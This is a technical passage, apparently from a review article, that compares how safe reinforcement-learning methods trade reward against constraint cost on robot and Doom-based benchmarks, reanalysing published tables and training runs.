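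The OmniSafe results show how much the choice of units matters. For six of the eight tasks, the table below gives the slope between the highest-reward policy with an average cost of at most 25 and the highest-reward unconstrained policy, calculated in three ways.

| Task | Best return within budget (cost) | Best unconstrained return (cost) | Return per unit of cost | Share of unconstrained return per 10 units of cost | Slope with both axes as shares of the unconstrained values |
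|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 19.2 (21.4) | 27.2 (45.9) | 0.32 | 11.9% | 0.55 |
| Button | 9.5 (25.0) | 32.0 (124.0) | 0.23 | 7.1% | 0.88 |
| Hopper | 1,716 (7.5) | 3,218 (882) | 1.7 | 0.53% | 0.47 |
| Walker2d | 3,207 (15.0) | 6,240 (903) | 3.4 | 0.55% | 0.49 |
| Ant | 3,262 (12.1) | 6,027 (933) | 3.0 | 0.50% | 0.46 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,965 (2.4) | 6,922 (919) | 4.3 | 0.62% | 0.57 |

In raw units, Half-Cheetah has the steepest line, about 19 times as steep as Button's. When the return is divided by the unconstrained return, Goal has the steepest line, 24 times as steep as Ant's. When the cost is also divided by the unconstrained cost, Button has the steepest line, and Goal ranks in the middle of the running tasks.

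None of these suits every purpose. The second suits an engineer who cares about each violation, provided that a violation means the same thing in both tasks. A step inside a hazard area clearly doesn't mean the same thing as a step slightly above a speed limit. The third makes a task look steeper or flatter depending on how often the unconstrained robot commits violations. The four running tasks look so alike in the last two columns partly because their designers set every speed limit at half of a reference speed.

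Changing the units of either axis multiplies it by a constant, which changes slopes but leaves a straight line straight and a concave curve concave. So it makes sense to say that Circle has a knee and Button doesn't, even though comparing the steepness of Circle and Hopper makes little sense.

### Fixed, gradient-updated and PID-updated multipliers

A curve traced with fixed weights also depends on how well policies train under those weights. In the first version, Spoor and colleagues compared the fixed weight that met a budget of 25 with a multiplier updated by gradient steps during training. The multiplier reached the same return as the fixed weight on Circle and Goal, and a higher return on Button and Push.

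With perfect training, the adjustable multiplier and the fixed weight would perform equally well, so the difference comes from how the robot learns. The adjustable multiplier starts at 0.001, so the robot initially learns the task with almost no regard for safety, and the rising penalty then pushes it back towards the budget. A robot with a fixed weight faces the full penalty from the first step and learns more cautiously. On the harder tasks, it may never discover behaviour that the robot with the adjustable multiplier finds early on. The curve through 25 fixed weights can therefore lie below policies that the same study produced by other means.

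Adjustable multipliers have a weakness of their own, the swings described earlier. They arise because λ is at its highest just as the cost comes back down to the limit, which makes the robot too cautious. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering and borrowed the standard remedy, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

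Δ is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the budget, I is the running total of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost. The three constants K weight these terms. With only the I term, the rule reduces to the gradient update. The Δ term reacts at once to a violation, and the ∂ term reacts to a rising cost, even one still under the budget.

In the first version, Spoor and colleagues compared the two update rules at a cost budget of 25, with six seeds each. The table gives the best return achieved within the budget and the share of training steps, counted after a run first met the budget, in which the cost exceeded it.

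| Task | Gradient-updated: best return | Gradient-updated: over budget | PID-updated: best return | PID-updated: over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never met the budget | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID does better than the gradient update on Circle and Push, but worse on Goal and Button. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID isn't a plug-and-play improvement. That seems fair, but their settings made the PID controller very weak. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues got their best-known results with K_P at 0.25 and 1. The gradient update used a step size of 0.035, so it responded to the same accumulated violations 350 times as strongly as PID did.

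The slow growth of the PID multiplier may be all that went wrong on Goal. If the cost stays 25 above the budget, the multiplier grows by about 0.0025 per update and needs some 1,600 updates to reach 4. At one update per batch of 20,000 steps, that takes 32 million steps. Spoor and colleagues tried fixed weights of up to 7.5 on Goal, most of them above 3, so the multiplier may not have had time to reach a useful value. They acknowledge that they tested only one configuration. The slow growth could also account for some of the calm behaviour they observed in the PID runs.

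The variation between runs is large enough to change several of these rankings. On Hopper, OmniSafe reports a return of 962 for PPO with the gradient-updated multiplier, with a standard deviation of 753. A different constrained method on the same task gets 1,716 with a standard deviation of 6. Some of the PPO runs must have failed almost completely, and the average of a small sample depends largely on whether it includes one such run or three. Costs are just as erratic. The gradient-updated policies for Goal average a cost of 25.8 in that benchmark, close to the budget of 25, but the standard deviation is 35, so individual results are far from the budget.

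### Which budgets to test

Spoor and colleagues recommend budgets for each task, and the shapes of their curves show why a single budget doesn't suit all eight. On Goal, the return more than triples as the cost rises from about 9 to about 25, so two methods could easily rank differently at those two budgets. On Hopper, budgets of 25 and 350 lead to the same return, so testing both reveals almost nothing about the trade-off. A third budget beyond the plateau would be far more informative. On Circle, the interesting differences are at costs below 10, and a benchmark that uses only the customary budget of 25 misses them.

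Comparing returns at different costs is also more misleading when the curve is steep. In the OmniSafe benchmark on Goal, one method has a return of 20.5 at a cost of 28.8, and another has a return of 18.5 at a cost of 23.0. The first method's return is two points higher, but only that method exceeded the cost budget. At the slope of 0.98 measured by Spoor and colleagues, the extra cost should have raised the return by almost six points. On Hopper's plateau, the same extra cost would have made no visible difference to the return.

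## Budget sweeps and penalty sweeps compared in image-based navigation

With perfect training, varying the budget and varying the penalty weight would trace the same frontier. HASARD, a set of six tasks presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, allows a direct comparison because its designers tried both in the same environments. The agents are characters in the video game Doom, not robots. The game's physics is crude, and the agents mostly choose from a short list of actions such as turning, jumping and firing. But like many robots, they must judge distances and spot hazards from a first-person camera image.

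In Precipice Plunge, the agent descends a cave and earns reward for the depth it reaches. The cost is the health it loses in falls. It can leap straight down and get badly hurt, or follow a winding path to the same depth with hardly any damage.

In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone. Carrying more at once saves trips, but an overloaded agent slows down and incurs a cost proportional to the excess weight. It incurs the full cost when it picks up a weapon and a tenth of that at every other step. An agent that is 50% over capacity for 100 steps therefore incurs a cost of about 5.

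In Remedy Rush, health vials are scattered among harmful items, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items above a lava floor, and its cost is the health it loses. The agent fires rockets at enemies in Collateral Damage and blows up barrels in Detonator's Dilemma, and in both tasks, killing bystanders adds to its cost.

### The budget sweep

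HASARD ran the budget sweep with PPOLag, which is PPO with a gradient-updated multiplier, at the easiest of three difficulty levels. The budgets were 25, 50 and 75 for Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for the other three tasks. Tighter budgets lowered the reward, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in budget. The paper shows these results as training curves, and its main results table gives final figures for the middle budget. At that budget, PPOLag's average cost was within 13% of the budget on every task, though slightly above it on five of the six.

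The strictest setting had a budget of zero and changed the rules so that, for example, touching lava ends the episode and an overloaded agent drops all its weapons. PPOLag earned between 0.01 and 1.15 on five tasks, which means it had learned to do almost nothing. On Precipice Plunge, however, it earned 194.4, more than the 147.2 it earned with a budget of 50 under the ordinary rules. An agent that climbed down just as carefully under the ordinary rules should do at least as well, so the policy trained with a budget of 50 must be well below the frontier.

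### The penalty sweep

The penalty sweep uses PPOCost, which is PPO with a fixed penalty weight, at weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Some of the published rewards look impossible. On Precipice Plunge, PPOCost has a reward of 609.7 at a weight of 0.1, but the reward depends on depth, and agents that reach the bottom get about 243.

The likely cause is a bookkeeping error. PPOCost trains on reward minus penalty, so the penalty has to be added back before its rewards can be compared with those of other methods. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention this step when they plot HASARD's archived runs. If the software added back the whole cost C at every weight w, instead of w times C, the published figure is

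$$R_{\text{published}} = R - wC + C = R + (1-w)\,C$$

Subtracting (1 − w)C reduces the 609.7 to 242.1. It reduces the reward at a weight of 0.5 from 441.6 to 242.0, which is also just below the maximum. The correction is zero at a weight of 1. Each table cell gives the published reward, the corrected reward and, in brackets, the cost.

| Task | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
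| Armament Burden | 16.4 → 8.2 (9.1) | 3.9 → 3.0 (1.6) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) |
| Volcanic Venture | 128.6 → 45.6 (92.2) | 42.3 → 32.7 (19.1) | 25.9 (6.0) | 17.6 → 19.8 (2.1) |
| Precipice Plunge | 609.7 → 242.1 (408.4) | 441.6 → 242.0 (399.1) | 196.9 (2.3) | 203.5 → 204.7 (1.2) |
| Remedy Rush | 94.9 → 49.5 (50.5) | 57.0 → 45.5 (23.1) | 18.3 (6.0) | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) |
| Collateral Damage | 109.6 → 72.4 (41.3) | 86.7 → 70.1 (33.2) | 64.8 (24.6) | 30.4 → 39.0 (8.6) |
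| Detonator's Dilemma | 35.3 → 23.3 (13.3) | 27.9 → 22.8 (10.3) | 18.4 (6.4) | 0.6 → 0.8 (0.2) |

The correction is an inference, but it also passes a test based on slopes. With ordinary penalty weights, each weight should lie between the slopes on either side of the policy it produces. The corrected slopes for Volcanic Venture, from left to right, are 1.59, 0.52 and 0.18, and each falls between two consecutive weights in the series 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Collateral Damage also passes, with slopes of 1.61, 0.61 and 0.29. Its published rewards would give a curve that gets steeper towards the right, which can't happen on a true frontier.

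On other tasks, some runs clearly settled on suboptimal policies. In Precipice Plunge, the agent trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 still leaps down the cave and scores about 42 after the penalty. The policy trained at a weight of 1 would score about 196 under the same penalty. In Remedy Rush, the agent trained at a weight of 2 does nothing and scores roughly 0, although the policy trained at a weight of 1 would score 6 with the same penalty.

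Chance also has a large effect. HASARD's main results include a separate set of PPOCost runs with a weight of 1. On Armament Burden, these runs earned a reward of 5.5 at a cost of 3.7, while the runs in the sweep earned 0.1 at a cost of 0.1.

### Which sweep covers the range better

The budget sweep is more evenly spaced than the penalty sweep but covers only part of the curve. Its budgets span about a tenth of the range between zero and the cost of an unconstrained agent on Remedy Rush and Precipice Plunge, and a little under half on Armament Burden.

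On Precipice Plunge, Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma, the penalty sweep ranges from almost no violations to at least 85% of the unconstrained cost. On Collateral Damage it reaches the full unconstrained cost, but its lowest cost is 8.6, well above the default budget of 5. The sweep also leaves large gaps. On Precipice Plunge, it has no points between costs of 2.3 and 399. On Armament Burden, even the smallest penalty weight gives a cost of only 9, less than a tenth of the unconstrained agent's.

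Setting a budget is a much better way to reach a chosen cost than setting a penalty weight. None of the four weights produces a cost within 20% of the default budget on any task, and the same weight produces very different costs on different tasks. A weight of 1 leads to a cost of 0.1 on Armament Burden and 24.6 on Collateral Damage. An engineer tracing a whole curve could get the advantages of both sweeps by doubling the budget at each step, from about 1 up to the unconstrained cost.

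Neither sweeping the budget nor sweeping the penalty weight consistently finds better policies. PPOLag dominates the nearest penalty-sweep policy on Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma. On Armament Burden, the penalty-sweep policy with a weight of 0.1 gets more reward than PPOLag at about a sixth of the safety cost. PPOLag's objective does little to push cost far below the budget there, even if a lighter load would also increase reward.

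### The other methods on the same plot

HASARD also tests PPOPID, which updates the multiplier with a PID controller; PPOSauté, which shows the agent its remaining budget; and P3O, which raises the penalty when the agent violates the constraint. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets, at the easiest level. The default budget appears after each task name. The last row shows a newer method from Yu and colleagues.

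| Method | Armament (50) | Volcanic (50) | Precipice (50) | Remedy (5) | Collateral (5) | Detonator (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 9.7 (109.3) | 51.6 (172.9) | 243.4 (475.6) | 50.8 (52.4) | 78.6 (41.1) | 29.7 (14.3) |
| PPOCost, weight 1 | 5.5 (3.7) | 30.7 (5.4) | 237.7 (0.7) | 28.2 (6.8) | 68.7 (24.0) | 27.6 (8.5) |
| PPOLag | 7.5 (52.4) | 42.4 (52.0) | 147.2 (45.0) | 36.4 (5.3) | 29.1 (5.6) | 21.5 (5.6) |
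| PPOPID | 9.0 (49.8) | 45.2 (50.5) | 231.5 (43.9) | 38.2 (4.9) | 43.3 (5.0) | 26.5 (5.3) |
| PPOSauté | 2.3 (32.9) | 32.7 (62.0) | 241.4 (424.4) | 20.5 (9.2) | 26.1 (7.1) | 28.7 (8.8) |
| P3O | 8.6 (40.7) | 43.6 (46.1) | 242.5 (176.4) | 37.9 (4.8) | 46.5 (6.0) | 29.6 (6.6) |
| PPO-SDLA | 19.5 (12.8) | 44.5 (29.5) | 243.3 (43.1) | 39.1 (2.7) | 44.0 (3.0) | 27.2 (3.0) |

PPOPID dominates PPOLag on all six tasks. Across the three difficulty levels, it earns more reward in all 18 comparisons and has a lower cost in 16. This advantage for PID is much clearer than the one Spoor and colleagues found with their very weak controller.

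On every task in the table, whichever of PPOPID and P3O gets more reward also violates the constraint more, so the two methods differ only in the trade-off they make. Ranking methods by whether they meet the budget hides this. On Detonator's Dilemma, for example, P3O exceeds the budget of 5 by 1.6 and would rank below every method that meets it, even though it gets almost exactly as much reward as unconstrained PPO with less than half the constraint cost.

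On each task, at least one other method dominates PPOSauté. PPOCost's position varies most. It is far to the left on Armament Burden and far to the right on Collateral Damage, and P3O dominates it on Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma.

### Where the reward falls fastest

Taking the best of the original policies and the corrected penalty sweep gives a rough empirical frontier for each task.

Precipice Plunge has the sharpest knee. PPOCost gets 98% of the maximum reward at a cost of 0.7, so tightening the limit loses little reward until the limit falls below 0.7. Because the same policy meets all three budgets in the sweep, the true frontier can rise by no more than about 6 points between budgets of 25 and 75. Any larger change in PPOLag's reward over that range is due to how well PPOLag trained.

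On Armament Burden, the reward reaches 8.2 at a cost of 9, then gains only 1.5 over the next 100 units of cost. This knee is also below every budget tested.

The Remedy Rush frontier bends near the default budget. P3O earns a reward of 37.9 at a cost of 4.8, or about 8 points per unit of cost relative to standing still. From there to unconstrained PPO, the slope is about 0.27. The Detonator's Dilemma frontier is steep up to P3O's cost of 6.6 and flat beyond it. On both tasks, budgets from 2.5 to 7.5 cover the most sensitive part of the curve. Because standing still earns no reward and incurs no cost, the coin-flip argument implies that halving the budget can reduce the best possible reward by at most half.

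The Collateral Damage frontier bends near a cost of 5 but keeps rising, with a slope of about 1.3 up to a cost of 24 and 0.6 after that. This is the only task where the original methods lose a large share of the reward by staying near the default budget. PPOPID gets 55% of unconstrained PPO's reward. The Volcanic Venture frontier flattens more gradually. Its slope is about 3.3 between costs of 2 and 5, 0.3 from 5 to 46, and 0.06 from there to unconstrained PPO.

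### Newer runs on the same tasks

Yu and colleagues tested their method, PPO-SDLA, on all six tasks at all three levels, using only the default budgets. The new results move the knees of several frontiers to lower costs. On Remedy Rush, PPO-SDLA earns more reward than P3O at a little over half the cost. On Armament Burden, it earns a reward of 19.5, twice that of unconstrained PPO, at a cost of 12.8. That result dominates every older policy with a higher cost, which removes most of the old frontier.

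Part of the reason may be that PPO-SDLA enforces a stricter limit than its stated budget. It adds the policy's average cost to a second average that gives more weight to high-scoring episodes, and it starts penalising when the sum exceeds the budget. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost exceeds half the budget. On the three tasks with a budget of 5, PPO-SDLA has final costs of 2.7 to 3.0. On those tasks, it would therefore be fairer to compare it with PPOLag at a budget of 2.5 than at a budget of 5.

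Human scores suggest that the trained policies could still improve. Over ten episodes of Volcanic Venture, a human player averaged a reward of 57.1 and a cost of 46.0, beating unconstrained PPO on both measures. On Armament Burden, however, PPO-SDLA dominates the human.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of interpreting images. In HASARD, giving each type of object its own colour in the images at the middle level of Armament Burden raised PPOPID's reward by 21% at a similar cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark with more realistic physics by the same first author, compared camera images with numerical sensor readings. On three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward from images, and the constrained methods found it harder to stay within the budget. On the other five tasks, even unconstrained PPO learned nothing useful from images.

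CRAX also helps show how far to trust small differences between points. With five training runs per method, as in HASARD's main results, the 95% confidence interval on a final score in CRAX extended about 22% either side of the average, compared with 40% for three runs. Settings unrelated to safety can matter even more. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far PPO may change its policy in one update on a box-pushing task, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

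## One trained policy run at many levels of caution

Spoor and colleagues needed 2,000 training runs for their eight curves. With a single policy that covers the whole range of penalty weights, ten runs per task would be enough, or 80 in total, and each further point on a curve would require only some test episodes.

The policy takes its caution setting as an input alongside the robot's sensor readings. The setting may be a multiplier, a risk level or a cost budget. Training varies this setting, so the robot meets similar obstacles under strict and lenient settings and can learn a different response to each. The network that estimates how well an action will turn out must also receive the setting, because squeezing past a table leg may be good at one setting and bad at another.

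### A multiplier as the input

In 2023, Lee, Heo and colleagues, in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a navigation policy that takes the multiplier λ as an input. Their method, DVAC, draws a random λ for each training episode. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, the robot learns to maximise the sum over the episode of

$$\hat r_\lambda = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda}$$

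where r and c are the reward and cost of a step. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the scores on a similar scale and doesn't change which policy is best.

An operator usually has a budget in mind, not a value of λ. DVAC finds a matching λ by binary search, which works because the best policy's cost never rises as λ rises. To see why, let π be the best policy at λ and π′ the best at a larger value λ′. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own setting:

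$$R(\pi)-\lambda C(\pi)\ge R(\pi')-\lambda C(\pi')$$
$$R(\pi')-\lambda' C(\pi')\ge R(\pi)-\lambda' C(\pi)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and gives (λ′ − λ)(C(π) − C(π′)) ≥ 0, so the cost of π′ is no higher than that of π. The search starts in the middle of the range and uses a second network to predict the cost at that λ. If the predicted cost is over budget, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten such steps narrow a range of 0 to 10 to a width of about 0.01.

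The search has the same gaps as a penalty sweep, such as the jump in cost from 10 to 30 in the invented cluttered room. A neural network probably smooths such a jump, but a tiny change in λ near it could still change the cost a lot.

Lee and colleagues predict the cost in one of two ways. They either average over situations stored during training or use the robot's latest situation and keep adjusting λ as it drives. They compared the two by training a robot among eight hazards and then testing it among four and among twelve:

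| Basis of the search | Return, 4 hazards | Cost, 4 hazards | Return, 12 hazards | Cost, 12 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored situations | 24.2 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| Latest situation | 25.8 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 33.2 |

The paper emphasises that the second version cuts the cost by 9% in the crowded room and gets a higher return in the sparse one. But it also loses 17% of the return in the crowded room and raises the cost by 39% in the sparse one, so neither version dominates. Using the latest situation makes the robot less cautious in the sparse room and more cautious in the crowded one. The slope between the two versions is 0.33 in the sparse room and 0.68 in the crowded one.

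For the simulated frontiers, the team used the Goal and Button tasks from Safety Gym, each with a point-like robot and a car. They replaced the usual count of unsafe steps with a smooth cost, which is 0.5 per step at the edge of a hazard and about 0.12 at a distance of 0.2. A careful robot therefore accumulates cost from near misses too. In Goal with the point-like robot, DVAC's settings range from a policy with an average cost of 10.1 to one with a return of 28.0.

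The comparison methods were SAC-PID, which adjusts the multiplier with a PID-style controller, and CPO and OffTRC, which limit how far each update can change the policy. DVAC's curve is at least as safe as these methods on three of the four tasks. On Button with the point-like robot, it is less safe and earns less reward. Lee and colleagues say that it is hard to finish this task while keeping costs low, and that the policy failed to learn the whole range.

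They then trained policies in simulation for a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and ran them on the real machine without further training. The robot used a laser scanner to drive to a series of goals among walls, obstacles and pedestrians. Coming within 20 cm of a wall or obstacle ended the episode and added extra cost. The table gives return, with cost in brackets.

| Method | Sparse simulation | Crowded simulation | Real robot |
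|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-PID | 24.5 (19.8) | 22.3 (83.8) | 26.1 (27.6) |
| CPO | 22.6 (18.4) | 20.8 (81.4) | 22.8 (27.5) |
| OffTRC | 22.9 (12.0) | 19.8 (69.8) | 27.4 (17.6) |
| DVAC | 21.0 (16.1) | 17.9 (68.4) | 25.0 (3.7) |

On the real robot, DVAC scores 9% lower than OffTRC with about a fifth of the cost. The simulations don't show such a large advantage, and OffTRC dominates DVAC in the sparse one. The table also includes only one DVAC setting for the real robot. DVAC and OffTRC are the only undominated methods there, so the real-world frontier consists of one point from each algorithm, with a slope of 0.17 between them.

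### A risk level as the input

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) report that one trained policy for a wheeled robot can adapt to a wide range of risk levels. The risk level, β, is between 0 and 1. The algorithm learns the whole distribution of possible returns, and the robot picks actions to maximise the mean of the worst share β of them, a measure called conditional value at risk. At β = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at β = 0.1 only the worst tenth of returns counts. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a collision, with smaller rewards for progress and a small penalty per step.

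An invented choice between two routes shows how β works. The bold route returns 12 in 95% of episodes and −8 in the 5% that include a collision, and the cautious route always returns 10. For β of at least 0.05, the bold route's score is

$$\frac{0.05\times(-8)+(\beta-0.05)\times 12}{\beta}=12-\frac{1}{\beta}$$

The two routes tie at β = 0.5. The robot takes the bold route above that value and the cautious route below it, so a sweep over many risk levels gives only two points. If the bold route led to collisions in 1% of episodes, the tie would move to β = 0.1. The same risk level can therefore allow very different collision rates, so an operator can't treat β as a limit on the collision rate.

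A risk sweep may also miss the frontier between success and collisions, because it varies caution about low returns, which can have other causes, such as a slow detour. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) argues that training with a single tail-risk number exposes the robot to too narrow a range of preferences. Its method trains with many weightings of good and bad outcomes and optimises against the worst of them. In tests across several simulated environments and vehicles, this reduced collisions and raised task success, so the earlier policies were below the frontier. However, optimising for the worst weighting produces a single conservative policy, so the method does not trace a curve.

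*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies the tail measure to cost instead of return, using a policy that takes its cost budget as an input. At the default settings, a confidence level of 0.9 and a threshold of 10, the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes may be at most 10. A policy that exactly meets this limit could have an average cost over all episodes anywhere from 1, if the other nine tenths are free of violations, to 10, if every episode has the same cost. A plot of average cost therefore can't use the threshold as the horizontal position.

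### The frontier of a dataset

In offline training, a robot learns from recorded episodes without any trial and error of its own. Each recorded episode has a return and a cost, so researchers can plot a frontier before they train anything. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the frontier of a dataset 𝒯 at a cost limit κ as the highest return of any recorded episode τ within that limit:

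$$\text{PF}(\kappa)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T} R(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\tau)\le\kappa$$

Suppose the five original policies in the cluttered room were five recorded episodes. At a limit of 25, the best episode within the limit is B, with a return of 18, and the best episode beyond it is E, with 23. The limit costs 5 points, or 22% of the highest return. Liu and colleagues give the same percentage for their five tasks at a limit of 10:

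| Task | Share of the highest recorded return lost by staying within a cost of 10 |
|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.5% |
| Ant-Run | 4.0% |
| Car-Circle | 5.6% |
| Drone-Circle | 20.8% |
| Drone-Run | 28.1% |

In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends outside them or above a speed threshold. The frontier for Car-Run is almost flat because the car is easy to control and its surroundings are simple, so the limits barely reduce the reward it can earn.

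Policies trained on the Car-Run data show the same flatness. A policy that imitates only safe episodes scores 97.2 at a cost of 0.1, on a scale where 100 is the best recorded return, while another scores 101.5 at a cost of 175. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so the second policy breaks a rule in nearly nine steps out of ten to gain about four points. In Drone-Run, imitating safe episodes scores 32.7 at a cost of 0, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) scores 63.6 at a cost of 5.8, and imitating episodes near the dataset's frontier scores 75.4 at a cost of 34.4. The return gained per unit of cost falls from 5.3 points between the first two policies to 0.4 between the last two.

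A dataset's frontier can lie above the true frontier because it uses single episodes, some of which start from lucky positions. It can also lie far below because it contains only what the data-collecting robot happened to do. Liu and colleagues collected their data while training a robot under a violation budget that they gradually loosened, from 5 to 80 in most tasks. The episodes with few violations therefore tend to come from early, less skilled policies. In Drone-Run, the budget began to loosen after only 10 rounds of training, compared with 50 in Car-Run, so some of Drone-Run's steepness may come from this schedule rather than the task.

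### How the Constrained Decision Transformer uses a budget

CDT uses the same kind of network as a language model, but it predicts actions instead of words. Its inputs are the robot's last ten steps, the return the robot should still earn and the cost it may still incur. After each step, the program reduces these two amounts by the reward and cost the robot just received.

An operator can easily request a return that is impossible within the cost limit. In the cluttered room, a return of 23 within a cost of 25 would require the robot to match E while staying under a limit that E breaks. Liu and colleagues prepare CDT for such requests by adding copies of good safe episodes with false labels. Here they would copy episode B and label it as an answer to the request for 23 and 25. The network learns from these copies to keep to the requested cost and give up the requested return. The average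 cost over the five tasks is 0.72 times the limit with the copies and 1.54 times without them.

### When the cost is part of the reward

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*. Their method, TREBI, uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections. Here the sample is a plan for the robot's next movements. Each correction pushes the plan towards a higher return. If the plan's predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, the correction also pushes it towards a lower cost. The robot carries out the first action, subtracts its cost from the budget and plans again. The budget affects only the planning, so the operator can change it without retraining anything.

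On the simulated runners Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, the cost of a step is the robot's speed. This makes a conflict unavoidable, because forward speed also earns reward. If Hopper stays upright for T steps, with forward speed v and effort penalty e at each step, its standard reward adds up, without discounting, to

$$R=\sum_t (1+v_t-e_t)\;\le\; T+\sum_t |v_t| = T+C$$

With a budget of d, the return therefore cannot exceed T + d. Any forward movement incurs some cost, unlike a collision with a table leg, which a wheeled robot can learn to avoid entirely. Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks charge no cost below a speed limit, so a slow robot can earn a fair return without any violation. The frontier for TREBI's version of Hopper should rise steadily with the budget until faster running takes too much effort or causes too many falls.

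Lin and colleagues discount the cost by 1% per step in these tasks, so speed at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same speed at the start. A robot can exploit this by starting slowly and running later, which uses less of its budget.

TREBI's tests come closer to a full curve than most. Lin and colleagues ran it at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a maximum budget. For the runners, that maximum is the cost of planning without a limit. They also tried 100 randomly chosen budgets on the runners and two other tasks. TREBI aims to keep every episode within the budget, which is stricter than limiting the average, so the best possible return is the same or lower.

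### Budget-conditioned reachability

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) separate safety from reward. Their method, BCRL, first learns from recorded data the lowest future cost the robot can achieve after each possible action. It then trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible from actions whose lowest future cost fits within the remaining budget. The policy takes this budget as an input.

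Subtracting costs from the budget fails when an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10, and an action costs nothing now but is equally likely to lead to a situation where the lowest future cost is 4 or one where it is 12. The average is 8, so the action fits within the budget, but in the second situation the robot has only 10 left and needs at least 12. BCRL instead sets the new budget to the lowest future cost of the situation the robot ends up in, plus the 2 units it had to spare. The new budget is 6 or 14, which averages 10. The robot may exceed its original budget in the second situation because its budget is smaller in the first.

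This rule can exclude policies that would meet the budget on average, so BCRL's curve may lie below the true frontier. Brahmanage and Kumar measured the gap in a small grid world where they could calculate the best policy exactly. At both budgets they tried, BCRL earned slightly less than the optimum when the robot's movements were unreliable. The gap closed as the movements became more predictable.

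They also tested BCRL on 38 standard offline tasks against other methods that accept new budgets. The table gives the average normalised reward and, in brackets, the cost as a multiple of the budget. CAPS and LSPC are methods from 2025.

| Tasks | CDT | CAPS | LSPC | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21) | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.36 (0.76) | 0.34 (1.10) | 0.38 (0.57) |
| BulletGym (8) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.57 (0.86) | 0.60 (1.01) | 0.58 (0.67) |
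| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9) | 0.42 (0.80) | 0.38 (0.54) | 0.74 (1.24) | 0.69 (0.81) |

BCRL's average cost is within the budget on all 38 tasks. BCRL dominates CAPS in the first two groups, and in the driving tasks it earns far more reward than CDT at almost the same cost. CDT earns more reward than BCRL in the first two groups, but at a higher cost. BCRL uses only 57% of its budget in the first group, so it might match part of CDT's extra reward there by using more of the budget. The figures are averages over three budgets, so they don't show a curve of reward against cost.

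Brahmanage and Kumar used two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait to train policies that steer a simulated ship through heavy traffic. They report both success and violation rates, where a violation means coming within 555 metres of another vessel. CCAC is a fourth method that adapts to new budgets.

| Policy | Close encounters | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
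| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| Human captains | 30% | 100% |

No policy dominates another, but the curve fails the coin-flip test because a random mix of CCAC and CAPS beats LSPC. A ship that used each of the two in half its episodes would have the same rate of close encounters as LSPC and succeed in about 37% of episodes instead of 23%. CCAC is a strange policy to mix in, since its ship never arrives and averages 21 metres per second, almost five times the captains' speed. The difference in close encounters between CAPS and BCRL is within the variation between runs.

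### Requested and actual cost

The conditioned policies often incur less cost than their limit allows. DVAC's search produced costs between 63% and 100% of the threshold on the four Safety Gym tasks. At a limit of 10, CDT's costs were between 4.5 and 8.8 on its five tasks. When Liu and colleagues raised the requested cost, the actual cost rose with it and stayed below the request. The actual cost levelled off once the request exceeded the highest cost in the data, so the right end of the curve depends on the dataset.

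CDT was less reliable on a wider range of tasks. When Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on 38 tasks, its average cost exceeded the budget on 17 of them, but stayed within the budget on all five that Liu and colleagues had used.

Low budgets are the hardest to meet. On Hopper and Walker2d, TREBI kept nearly every episode within the budget at 60% of the maximum and above. At 20% and 40%, on some tasks, neither TREBI nor any of the methods compared with it met the budget even on average. For one Hopper dataset, the maximum is 130, so the lowest budget is 26. With discounting, this corresponds to a steady speed of about 0.26, compared with 1.3 at the maximum.

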